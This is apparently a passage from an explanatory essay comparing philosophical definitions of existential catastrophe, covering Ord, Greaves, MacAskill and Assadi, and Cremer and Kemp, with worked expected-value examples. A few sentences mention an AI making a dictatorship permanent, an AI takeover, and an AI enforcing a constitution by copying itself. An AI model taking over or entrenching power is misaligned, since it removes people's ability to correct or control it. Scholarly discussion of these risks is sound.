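On the best-conduct reading, potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action open to it. This is closer to everyday usage, in which a gifted pupil who refuses to study still has potential. Greaves rejects this reading, since many existential catastrophes are dangerous precisely because we do not expect people to act well. Under a dictatorship, the best course is for the dictator to resign and the police to go home. If they did, the future might again be worth nearly 100 units, so on this reading the takeover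 would have destroyed almost no potential.

Someone could defend this reading by treating the rulers as an obstacle and asking only what everyone else could achieve. The chance of escape might then remain close to 1%, and the takeover would count as a catastrophe. But this defense requires a rule about whose choices count as humanity's. It also fits badly with Ord's remark that our potential is what humanity can achieve through the combined actions of every human being.

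Greaves concludes that it would be less confusing to drop "potential" from the official definition and refer directly to expected value. Convergence Analysis, however, distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. If potential is just expected value, an event that makes humanity almost certain to waste its opportunities counts the same as one that takes them away. That seems right for deciding what to prevent, because the future is equally bad in both cases, but it is less satisfying for anyone who thinks a people's freedom to choose badly has value in itself.

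### The Long Reflection

Ord's decision to leave "potential" open fits his plan for the future, which The New York Review of Books describes as a three-step "grand strategy". Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is very low. It would then begin what he calls the Long Reflection, a period for working out which future would best realise its potential, and would start creating that future only afterwards. In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord writes that existential security would give us "room to breathe" and time to consider what we truly desire.

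Proposed lengths for the reflection vary widely. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* cites Ord's "centuries (or more)", a research agenda's tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill's remark that it might take a million years.

Ord thinks humanity can take time to reflect. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies beyond our reach every year, but in *The Precipice* he puts the annual loss at only about one part in five billion. At that rate, ten thousand years of reflection would reduce what humanity could reach by about two millionths. A delay that lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by even one percentage point would be well worth that loss.

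This calculation gives "potential" some content by measuring the loss by how much of the universe humanity can still reach. Someone who sees no value in settling other galaxies would say the yearly loss is zero. Cremer and Kemp see Ord's attention to space settlement as a sign that his neutral wording rests on techno-utopian values.

### The circularity objection

Cremer and Kemp argue that the plan's first two steps are in the wrong order. Existential security requires a low risk of losing our potential, so we need to know what that potential is before we can tell whether it is safe. But we are supposed to work out what our potential is during the Long Reflection, which begins only once we are secure.

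They acknowledge the reasonable reply that we can recognise some threats to our potential without knowing everything it includes. A family that has not decided where to go on holiday still knows that it should not let someone steal the car. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove a great many plausibly good options at once. Most people would probably agree that extinction is worth avoiding.

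This reply works well for extinction, but less well for dystopia. Cremer and Kemp point out that we have to know something about what is morally valuable before we can call a future dystopian, and we cannot postpone that judgment until the Long Reflection. For example, Ord describes a world with one permanent fundamentalist religion, but a sincere believer may see that world as the fulfilment of humanity's potential. If Ord's plan includes preventing it, he has already taken a side in a debate that was meant to happen during the Long Reflection.

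A more serious problem is that achieving security may itself close off options. Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, critics whom EA Forum cites, argue that nearly eliminating existential risk would almost certainly require large and irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and human enhancement. The Long Reflection was meant to consider these questions. Agreeing on which disasters to avoid does not solve this problem, because two people can both want to prevent an engineered plague but disagree about whether permanent worldwide surveillance is an acceptable way to do it. In Cremer and Kemp's simpler example, a transhumanist may regard slower technological progress as a risk to humanity's potential, while someone else regards faster progress as the risk.

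There is still a practical case for starting with security. In a reply to Forethought's essay against maxipok, one reader suggests that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world. Getting them to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for deciding, would be much harder. If agreement is scarce, it makes sense to start where it is most likely, although that starting point still involves value judgments. Cremer and Kemp similarly suggest in a footnote that it may be easier to specify dystopias that we should avoid under most theories of value than to develop a shared idea of potential. A list of such dystopias would still depend on value judgments, but only minimal ones.

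William MacAskill, who promoted the Long Reflection with Ord, now treats it as one version of a broader aim. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines "viatopia" as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. Such a state might include goods that help a society pursue almost any goal, like the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want. The provisional list includes material abundance, technological capability, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe.

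This makes low risk one of several conditions for a good future instead of a separate first stage, but it does not remove the disagreement about values. For example, an anarcho-primitivist would not accept that technological capability is useful no matter what a society wants.

### Defining the loss as fewer options

Ord and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt have both suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. One possible advantage is that some scientific settings discourage openly evaluative language. Greaves is not convinced, because she thinks the concept of existential catastrophe can remain evaluative while scientists study particular events, such as lock-in through artificial intelligence, in more neutral terms.

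Replacing "potential" with the number of options available to humanity would make Ord's definition descriptive. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that greatly reduces that number. A participant in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a 2015 report by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, attributes this idea to Daniel Dewey. It would appeal to anyone who wants to keep the future open, because it does not require them to decide which options are good.

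The same participant thinks the idea is "kind of doomed" because an objective count of options would turn into a quantity nobody cares about. It would be a count of physical states, based on how many particles we control, how many arrangements they can take, or how much energy we have.

It is hard to decide what counts as one option. A prisoner with a hundred different pebbles can lay them out in a row in about 10^158 orders, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet we would not say the prisoner has many options, because the differences between those orders do not matter. Ignoring them requires a value judgment about which differences do matter. Without one, the count mostly depends on how much matter and energy people control, so a tyranny that ruled a galaxy would have more options than a free society on Earth.

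Counting options also gives good and bad ones the same weight, so an event that made a thousand kinds of slavery impossible would count as a loss. Cremer and Kemp similarly point out that Ord, who wants to avoid closing off possible futures, presumably wants to keep only the morally valuable ones. Extinction leaves no options, however they are counted, because nobody is left to choose. But if counting gives clear results only for extinction, it has little advantage over a definition that simply refers to extinction.

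### Ord's later work

Ord returned to the subject in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*. He represents the future as a curve showing how much value humanity produces at each moment. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, which equals the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. A future that lasts twice as long at the same average is therefore worth twice as much.

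In this framework, an existential catastrophe leaves so little value that Ord treats the remainder as zero. He left the threshold vague in 2020, but in a footnote he now specifies that at most about a tenth of the future's value could remain. He measures the loss against the future humanity would otherwise have had, which may be much worse than the best possible future. This brings him closer to Greaves's expected-value reading, although most of the chapter compares particular futures rather than probabilities.

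The chapter also shows how much of the future's value can depend on things other than existential risk. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers of our time, and some action raises this to 81%. The expected value of the future rises by a factor of 81/80, or 1.25%. An action that made every future moment 1.25% better would do as much good. Ord calls such a change an "enhancement". He thinks real enhancements are hard to find, because people might have made most improvements later anyway, whereas the loss from an existential catastrophe is by definition irreversible or nearly so. The most promising cases involve lock-in. If humanity's values will become fixed at some point, improving them before then could make a permanent difference.

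Bringing progress forward usually does much less good than improving humanity's chance of survival. For a future of a million years, Ord estimates that advancing all progress by a year would be about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, which he thinks is much easier to achieve. Even that estimate assumes that an external cause, such as a dying sun, fixes the date when humanity ends. If faster progress also brings forward the technology that destroys us, humanity simply loses a year of its existence.

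Ord still does not say what is valuable. The curve could measure happiness alone, or it could include equality, art, knowledge or the environment. He assumes that value is at least roughly a quantity, and that we can assign each part of it to a time and add up the parts. Totalism and some person-affecting views fit these assumptions, but a view that judges the future by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives does not. The framework also leaves out any part of morality that is not about value, such as unbreakable rules or certain personal freedoms. For example, if someone thinks tyranny is wrong mainly because it violates people's rights, the curve captures only part of their objection.

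### Verdicts on the five scenarios

Painless extinction (scenario 1) is an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition because nobody is left to realise humanity's potential. Ord makes an exception for extinction that comes after humanity has fulfilled its potential, but scenario 1 happens before then.

The three readings of potential can have different implications about extinction for a pessimist who expects humanity to do more harm than good. On the expected-value reading, extinction would be an improvement. On the best-conduct reading, it could still destroy enormous potential, because a pessimist may believe that humanity could create a wonderful future but doubt that it will. The same is true on the best-case reading if we ignore freak events such as the quantum fluctuation.

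The lasting low-technology society (scenario 2) is harder to classify. Ord says that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, anything that locks in that state, such as an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, is an existential catastrophe. On that view, scenario 2 counts if the people have permanently lost or renounced the ability to advance. But it does not fit easily into any of his three forms, because the people are not extinct, their civilisation has not collapsed, and it would be odd to call a fair and happy society a dystopia.

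If the people could advance at any time but keep deciding not to, their potential remains intact on the best-case and best-conduct readings, at least until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. On the expected-value reading, whether it remains intact depends on how likely they are to change their minds and how good advancing would be. Ord writes in the later chapter that descendants who reached other stars could survive at least a thousand times as long as the Earth remains habitable. If every year is equally valuable and humanity was otherwise on course for such a future, scenario 2 realises about a thousandth of that future's value, far below the one-tenth threshold. Someone who does not think a longer or larger future is much better need not accept this comparison.

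The dictatorship with a small chance of escape (scenario 3) is an existential catastrophe as Ord uses the term, because he includes cases with a remote chance of recovery. It counts as one even before anyone knows whether the regime will last. Only the expected-value reading clearly gives this result. The scenario is not an existential catastrophe under the best-case reading, or under the best-conduct reading if the rulers' own choices count as part of what humanity could do.

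Under Ord's definition, the peaceful replacement of humans by non-human successors (scenario 4) is not an existential catastrophe if the successors descend from us or are our creations. Since they care about one another, they seem to be moral agents of the kind Ord includes in "humanity". But he lists replacing ourselves with machines that cannot feel among the desired dystopias.

The war that kills half of humanity (scenario 5) is not an existential catastrophe, for the same reason as on Bostrom's definition. Even by Ord's measure, the galaxies we can still reach, a three-century delay loses only about six parts in a hundred million. But Cremer and Kemp note that Ord thinks large catastrophes deserve some resources partly because they can indirectly increase existential risk. That reason would apply during the war, because people living through it would not know that civilisation would recover.

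## Definitions by loss of expected value

Some definitions measure an existential catastrophe by how much it lowers the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves recommends reading Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) this way. Ord had helped to propose the idea before the book was published.

### Two dictatorships

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord test definitions on two imaginary regimes. One rules the whole world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But most of the damage happened when the regime took over, because after that it was only a matter of time before something drove humanity extinct. Bostrom's definition (lost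 potential for desirable development) places the catastrophe at the takeover, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord think is right.

The other regime is like the one in scenario 3, with a slight chance that humanity will escape. Bostrom's wording leaves unclear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe, and both answers seem odd. If it is not one, the term leaves out the kind of event people want to prevent. If it is one and humanity later escapes, a supposedly permanent loss turns out to be temporary.

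Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". A takeover that makes good futures much less likely is therefore a catastrophe as soon as it happens, even if humanity escapes a century later. The escape is a separate event that raises expected value again.

"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" uses "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. The word has the same role as "desirable" in Bostrom's definition and is just as open to interpretation.

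### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly raises expected value. They take "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe. Their main example is the origin of life, which may have made the Earth's future far more valuable than would be expected of a lifeless planet.

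Greaves suggests that future eucatastrophes might include settling space, enhancing human beings and building friendly artificial intelligence. These are more controversial examples than the origin of life. Someone who thinks human enhancement would corrupt us could accept the definition of a eucatastrophe but count enhancement as a catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition as comparing humanity with the best future it could reach, so missing a great opportunity is itself a catastrophe. Their own definition instead compares humanity with how things stood before the event. If life never starts on a suitable planet, they find it more natural to say that a eucatastrophe did not happen than that a catastrophe goes on for billions of years.

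### Greaves's formula

Greaves turns the definition into an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

V is the value of a possible future, and E[V] is its expected value given what we know now. E[V | C] is the expected value supposing C happens, so the left side is the loss of expected value from C. X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and the expression in brackets is the loss from X. Alpha (α) is Greaves's "large fraction", 0.9 or perhaps 0.5, so the loss from C must be more than 90% (or 50%) of the loss from X.

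The comparison with extinction solves a problem in the 2015 wording. Suppose the universe contains a vast number of happy aliens who will never interact with us. Human extinction would then destroy only a tiny fraction of all expected value, and might not count as an existential catastrophe. In Greaves's formula the aliens' happiness is part of both E[V] and E[V | X], so it cancels out.

Greaves also considers a simpler definition, based on the value that an event actually destroys, regardless of what anyone could have expected. Under this definition, helping someone across the road could be an existential catastrophe. It slightly changes the timing of many later events, which affects which children people conceive, and one of those children might found a permanent dictatorship. Greaves thinks this result is arguably strange, though perhaps not wrong. Using expected value avoids it, because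 nobody could have foreseen the connection.

Expected value requires probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they have objective ones in mind. Greaves points out that the probabilities of fundamental physics would not work. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the future that actually happens has always had a probability of 1, and no event can change that probability. She sees more promise in the chances that belong to larger-scale descriptions of the world, such as the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy estimated as "somewhere between one out of three and even". But it is hard to say which level of description is right.

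She therefore leans towards evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given the evidence a particular person has at a particular time. This creates a problem with past events. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, then supposing in 2023 that it happened doesn't change anyone's expectations, so the formula gives no loss. One answer is that the takeover was an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it.

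### Causing a loss and revealing one

The expression E[V | C] can mean two things, and Greaves uses a case called Secret lock-in to distinguish them. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the rulers have an artificial intelligence that makes their power permanent, which only their inner circle knows. Later, the public finds out. Intuitively, the existential catastrophe was the takeover, and the public only learns afterwards that it was permanent.

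A numerical example shows why the formula might give a different answer. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a permanent dictatorship is worth 5, and a dictatorship that people will eventually overthrow is worth 80. Before the discovery, the public's evidence supports a 20% chance that the regime is permanent. The expected value of the future is then 20% of 5 plus 80% of 80, which is 65.

*Conditioning* on the discovery means updating one's beliefs as if one had learned that it happened. Someone who learns that the public has found convincing proof of lock-in will conclude that the lock-in is almost certainly real, so the expected value falls from 65 to about 5. This 92% loss makes the discovery an existential catastrophe even if α is 0.9.

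*Counterfactual imaging* means working out what would happen if the discovery took place, while holding fixed everything it would not affect. Finding proof of a lock-in does not cause one, so if the regime is in fact temporary, it would still be temporary if people found such proof, and the proof would be misleading. The chance of lock-in therefore stays at 20% and the expected value at 65, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

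Greaves takes the method from decision theory, where philosophers use it in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to make a choice that is a sign of a reward but does not cause it. She only mildly prefers imaging, because counting the discovery as a catastrophe would probably not lead anyone to waste money on preventing it. It is hard to see how anyone could make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

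### Whether the loss must be permanent

The formula does not require the loss to be permanent. Greaves adds permanence as a separate condition to exclude the case of the sadist whose victims all suffer within a single century.

Permanence was also the source of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's difficulty with Bostrom's definition, so restoring it might seem to bring the difficulty back.

A footnote in Greaves's paper suggests a way to avoid this problem. For each later date, we can ask whether the event has greatly reduced the expected value of the future from that date onwards. The sadist's crimes fail this test because they do not reduce the expected value of the future from 2200 onwards. The dictatorship passes if we make the estimates at the time of the takeover, because the takeover lowers the expected value of the future from 2200, from 3000, and from every other later date while humanity might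 still exist. The small chance of escape makes each reduction slightly smaller but does not remove it.

The price of such conditions, as Greaves notes, is a more complicated and narrower definition.

### One example with two measures of value

A single scale can cover the scenarios from the start, with painless extinction at 0 and humanity's present outlook at 100. Suppose the dictatorship is worth 5 if it lasts, and an escape would bring the value back to 100. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 99% of 5 plus 1% of 100, or 5.95. The takeover has destroyed about 94% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe whether α is 0.5 or 0.9.

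For the low-technology society, the answer depends on V. A totalist who expects humanity to settle space unless something prevents it might give this society a value of 0.1, using Ord's estimate that people could last a thousand times longer among the stars. A humanist who cares about how well and how fairly people live, and gives little extra weight to larger populations or longer duration, might give it a value of 90. The table gives illustrative values for both.

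| Scenario | Totalist's value | Existential catastrophe? | Humanist's value | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Lasting low-technology society | 0.1 | Yes | 90 | No |
| Dictatorship with a small chance of escape | 5.95 | Yes | 5.95 | Yes |
| Non-human successors | 100 | No | 30 | Only if α is below 0.7 |
| Great loss followed by recovery | Almost 100 | No | 95 | No |

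These two people accept the same facts, probabilities and formula. They disagree about the low-technology society and the non-human successors only because they value different things. The formula is neutral in the sense that anyone who regards extinction as a great loss can use it, but they must supply V before they can use it to judge any scenario.

The verdicts also depend on what people expected beforehand. Greaves describes an abstract case in which one outcome is far better than its alternative, and the alternative is far better than extinction. Suppose that settling space is worth 100 and staying on Earth is worth 20. If each has a 50% chance, the expected value is 60. An event that rules out settlement lowers it to 20, which is a loss of two-thirds and an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5. But if settlement had only a 1% chance, the expected value was 20.8, and ruling out settlement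 lowers it by less than 4%, which is not an existential catastrophe even though humanity stays on Earth in both cases.

Definitions of this kind also require an event that causes the loss. Greaves thinks it is natural to call the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, but not humanity's failure ever to build one. If a world government permanently bans advanced technology, the ban could be an existential catastrophe on the totalist's values. If each generation in scenario 2 has other interests, a catastrophe may never occur, even though the totalist thinks that nearly everything has been lost.

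### When extinction is not a great loss

Greaves's benchmark works only for people who think premature extinction would be an enormous loss. Those who may disagree include person-affecting theorists, people who think humans do too much harm to animals, and people who give so much more weight to suffering than to happiness that the end of both could be an improvement.

The formula can fail badly. If extinction would not change expected value, the right side of the inequality is zero for every α, so any event that makes the future even slightly worse, such as a poor harvest, is an existential catastrophe. The results are stranger for a pessimist who puts the present outlook at −10 and extinction at 0. With α at 0.5, any event that leaves the outlook at −5 or below is an existential catastrophe. That includes an event that improves the outlook from −10 to −6 and an event that changes nothing.

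A less extreme view causes a milder problem. Suppose someone thinks that painless extinction is bad only because it cuts short the eight billion current lives. The war in scenario 5 cuts short four billion of them and leaves the survivors in poverty, so on this view it is more than half as bad as extinction. If α is 0.5 and the definition does not require permanence, the war counts as an existential catastrophe, even though civilisation recovers completely.

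People who hold such views may still want a term for the worst things that could happen to humanity. Greaves thinks the right benchmark depends on why they consider extinction not so bad. If their reason is the harm humans do to animals, she suggests counting only the intrinsic value of human lives and using the share of it that extinction would destroy as the benchmark. A global tyranny could then count as an existential catastrophe because of what it does to people. She leaves the other cases open. Someone mainly concerned with suffering would presumably want a benchmark based on misery, and would then count different events as catastrophes than a totalist would.

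### The cut-off

The value of α is also a matter of judgment. Greaves accepts that it is vague because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. But no fact about the world makes 50% or 90% the right figure, and in the table the choice determines whether the humanist should call the arrival of non-human successors an existential catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if a dictatorship takes over and the hope of escape later disappears, two existential catastrophes have occurred. This is true only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. On the numbers above, losing the hope of escape lowers the expected value from 5.95 to 5, a loss of 16%, well below the cut-off. If a permanent dictatorship were worth 0.1 instead of 5, the expected value would fall from about 1.1 to 0.1, a loss of 91%.

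A cut-off can also exclude large losses that come in stages. Suppose three events, a century apart, each destroy 40% of the remaining expected value of the future. It falls from 100 to 60, then to 36, then to 21.6. If the cut-off α is 0.5, none of the events is an existential catastrophe, although together they have destroyed 78% of the original value.

Expected value has no cut-off. Given a V and a set of probabilities, we can compare any two actions without deciding which outcomes are catastrophes. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi therefore question why people who care about the long-term future should concentrate on drastic losses.

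### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript b stands for a baseline in which we do nothing useful, and x stands for the action under consideration. Treating an existential catastrophe as worth zero, the change in expected value is

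(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The part after it is the *trajectory impact*, the gain from making a surviving future better.

In one example, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but lowers the value of a surviving future by 5%. If a surviving future without the government is worth 100, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100, or +1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The overall effect is −4, a loss of 4% of the value of a surviving future. Bostrom's maxipok rule is based only on the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, so it includes only the +1.

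Maxipok would be a safe guide if trajectory impacts were always tiny. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, that whatever we do, the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some very high value. They quote Bostrom's remark that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. They examine and reject three reasons for believing Dichotomy.

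One reason is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was nearly ideal. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even people with good intentions might use a galaxy's resources to build temples to the wrong god.

Another reason is that value might have a low ceiling. If a hundred billion people were living happily, freely and at peace in a restored natural world, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that this future is already close to the best possible. But the badness of suffering does not seem to be limited in the same way, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Since there are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, a universe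 devoted entirely to misery would, on this view, be more than 10^22 times as bad as utopia is good, so even a tiny chance of it would give humanity's survival negative expected value. Extinction would then be no loss, and Greaves's benchmark would fail as well.

The third reason is that the best use of resources might produce over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. Any future not devoted to that use would then be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, which suggests that the best experiences are far better than merely good ones. But most people would probably prefer ten years as good as their best moments so far to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience.

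MacAskill and Assadi's more general objection is that different groups may control different parts of the universe. If the groups that use their resources best hold 30% of all resources, the future will have roughly 30% of the value it could have had. One reader of the paper replies that the differences would average out across a huge number of groups, so most surviving futures would be about equally good and the main task would be to survive until the division. That seems right about the variation between territories. But the average would still depend on which values were common when the groups divided up space, and MacAskill and Assadi think people could influence this beforehand.

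They add that we should be unsure about all these questions. Averaging over theories that disagree about whether the future's value is all or nothing usually gives a spread of values, many of them in the middle.

Another possible defence of maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, because even dictatorships and changes in moral values eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this would support a narrower rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. That rule would give little reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the machines would carry on a civilisation that humans began. MacAskill and Assadi also think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself exactly and checking the copies against stored originals.

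How much value we could lose depends on what we compare the future with. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future would be only 10% as good as the best one we could feasibly reach. Removing all risk to survival would gain 20% of 10%, or 2% of the value of that best future. Making every surviving future as good as the best one would gain 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. He thinks improving the future is probably harder than ensuring survival, so he gives the two roughly equal priority.

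Greaves's scale does not count most of that 72% as a loss. Greaves sets the present outlook at 100, which in MacAskill's example is only 8% of the value of the best feasible future. If humanity survives and drifts into a mediocre future, as everyone expected, no event has lowered expected value, so by this definition no existential catastrophe has occurred.

### In defence of the narrower focus

Cotton-Barratt, who helped to write the 2015 definition, is not convinced by the case against maxipok. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt points out that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which cannot be true or false. It should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules that people might realistically follow. The world-government case shows that maxipok can go wrong, but so can every simple rule. MacAskill and Assadi suggest other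 aims, including renewal clauses in major treaties and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Cotton-Barratt welcomes these suggestions but says that their paper does not show that pursuing them would do more good than following maxipok.

Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. Many things could lock in a worse future, and most of those with predictable long-term effects may leave us with less than 10% of the value we would otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, and anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent them. A world government that preserves 95% of the value would be an unusual case.

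Whether this is plausible depends partly on V. Suppose a single religion becomes permanent everywhere, and its followers are healthy, prosperous and kind to one another. Someone who thinks freedom of thought is necessary for almost everything worthwhile might say the future has lost 95% of its value, while someone who cares mainly about happiness might say 5%. The first person can oppose the lock-in as an existential risk, but the second needs the idea of trajectory impact to explain why it matters.

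There is also a political argument for maxipok. The reader who imagined an agreement between the United States, China and Russia observed that avoiding catastrophe does not seem to commit anyone to a particular future. But if one group tries to improve the values that will govern the future, the others may see this as an attempt to take control.

That argument is strongest for extinction. It is weaker for the bad futures that humanity survives, which maxipok also covers, and disagreement becomes harder to avoid as the losses get smaller. MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges", which they define as events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Applying that standard takes a much more exact measure of value than recognising a disaster does. People may not even agree on whether a change is a gain or a loss. In the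 world-government case, they count less cultural diversity and more authoritarian control as a 5% loss, but a government that prizes order and unity could count the same changes as an improvement.

*Beyond Maxipok* treats avoiding existential risk as necessary but not sufficient for a very good future. It proposes preparing the world for a good process of collective reflection, a goal that might be easier to share. Since nobody yet knows what such a process would require, it advises against committing to any particular version now.

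## Cremer and Kemp's charge of techno-utopianism

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a broad attack on the values behind research on existential risk. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom had founded, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so the criticism came from inside the field. They argue that the field's definitions assume a moral outlook that few people share. Their objection to Bostrom's judgment about low-technology societies is part of this argument. They revised the paper as a book chapter in 2024 and kept its main claims.

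### The three pillars

Cremer and Kemp call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say that it rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism adds to totalism the claim that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being.

Cremer and Kemp set out the techno-utopian approach as three claims. The first is that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, especially in posthuman lives. The second is that failing to realise that value, or losing the capacity to, would be an existential catastrophe. The third is that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a catastrophe, by exceptional means if necessary. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two. For example, they might expect posthuman life to be marvellous but not think it a tragedy if humanity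 never reached it.

Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model of what many cases have in common. They point out that we can speak of capitalism in general even though capitalist countries differ. They find the approach in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, among other books, and accept that not every author holds every part of it.

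The model clearly shows how its three pillars support one another. Totalism makes the number of future lives matter, space settlement and digital minds make that number huge, and the case for strong longtermism follows by arithmetic. But the model is an ideal type, so it cannot establish what any particular author believes, and someone can accept one pillar without accepting the others. A totalist might think that unenhanced human beings have the best lives, and strong longtermism does not require totalism. The charge therefore has to be made against each definition separately.

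Beard and Torres (2024) draw finer distinctions in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field in the same anthology. They describe three overlapping waves of research. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and was openly transhumanist and utilitarian. The second grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It was not inherently committed to transhumanism, but its members usually understood "good" in utilitarian terms. The third draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and its researchers hold a wider range of ethical views.

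In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Cremer and Kemp treat this definition as a more abstract version of Bostrom's, while Beard and Torres say it differs markedly because Bostrom's relied on technological maturity. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The 2015 definition keeps Bostrom's concern with lost future value, but it is techno-utopian only when someone applies it with techno-utopian values.

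Concern about extinction also predates Bostrom's work. The manifesto that Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others issued in 1955 warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and emphasized that most people would die slowly of disease. This warning did not depend on a theory of posthuman value. Still, Bostrom was not the first to count future people. Beard and Torres report that the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another ten million years.

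### Evidence about who holds these views

Cremer and Kemp argue that utilitarianism is a minority view, citing a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Total utilitarians are a subset of utilitarians, who are themselves a subset of consequentialists.

That survey dates from 2009. Bourget and Chalmers, who ran it, report on a larger one from 2020 in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). The table gives the newer figures for the main theories of right action, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

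| Theory | Accept or lean towards it, perhaps with others | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

Neither figure for consequentialism can show whether support has risen or fallen since 2009. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the two surveys because the later one covered a wider group of philosophers, made it easier to endorse several answers and left out people who skipped the question.

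No theory in the table has a majority, so a field that relied only on virtue ethics, or only on deontology (the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good), would also be unrepresentative. The figures therefore support Cremer and Kemp's advice against relying on a single moral theory more strongly than they support a complaint about utilitarianism in particular.

The survey question is also about right action, while a definition of existential catastrophe needs only a view about which outcomes are better. A deontologist can agree with totalists that a world with more happy people is better but still refuse to kill anyone to bring it about. The share of philosophers who accept totalism could be higher or lower than 23.6%.

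Only 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the survey in 2020 completed it, and the questions came mostly from English-language traditions. Bourget and Chalmers do not treat the results as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on it.

For evidence about transhumanism, Cremer and Kemp rely on a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association. Of the 760 members who replied, 90% were male, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey covered only members of one organisation, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept its ideas. Plenty of people who have never called themselves transhumanists would like to live to 150 in good health.

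Some questions in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers are more relevant. In that survey, 64% thought human genetic engineering permissible and 19% did not. Asked about immortality, 45% said they would choose it and 41% said they would not. But 77% would refuse to enter an "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences they like, and 13% would enter.

Philosophers are fairly open to altering human biology, but few are attracted to simulated bliss. This fits Cremer and Kemp's complaint that techno-utopian writers offer pleasant, often virtual experiences in which purpose, virtue, love and justice are not central.

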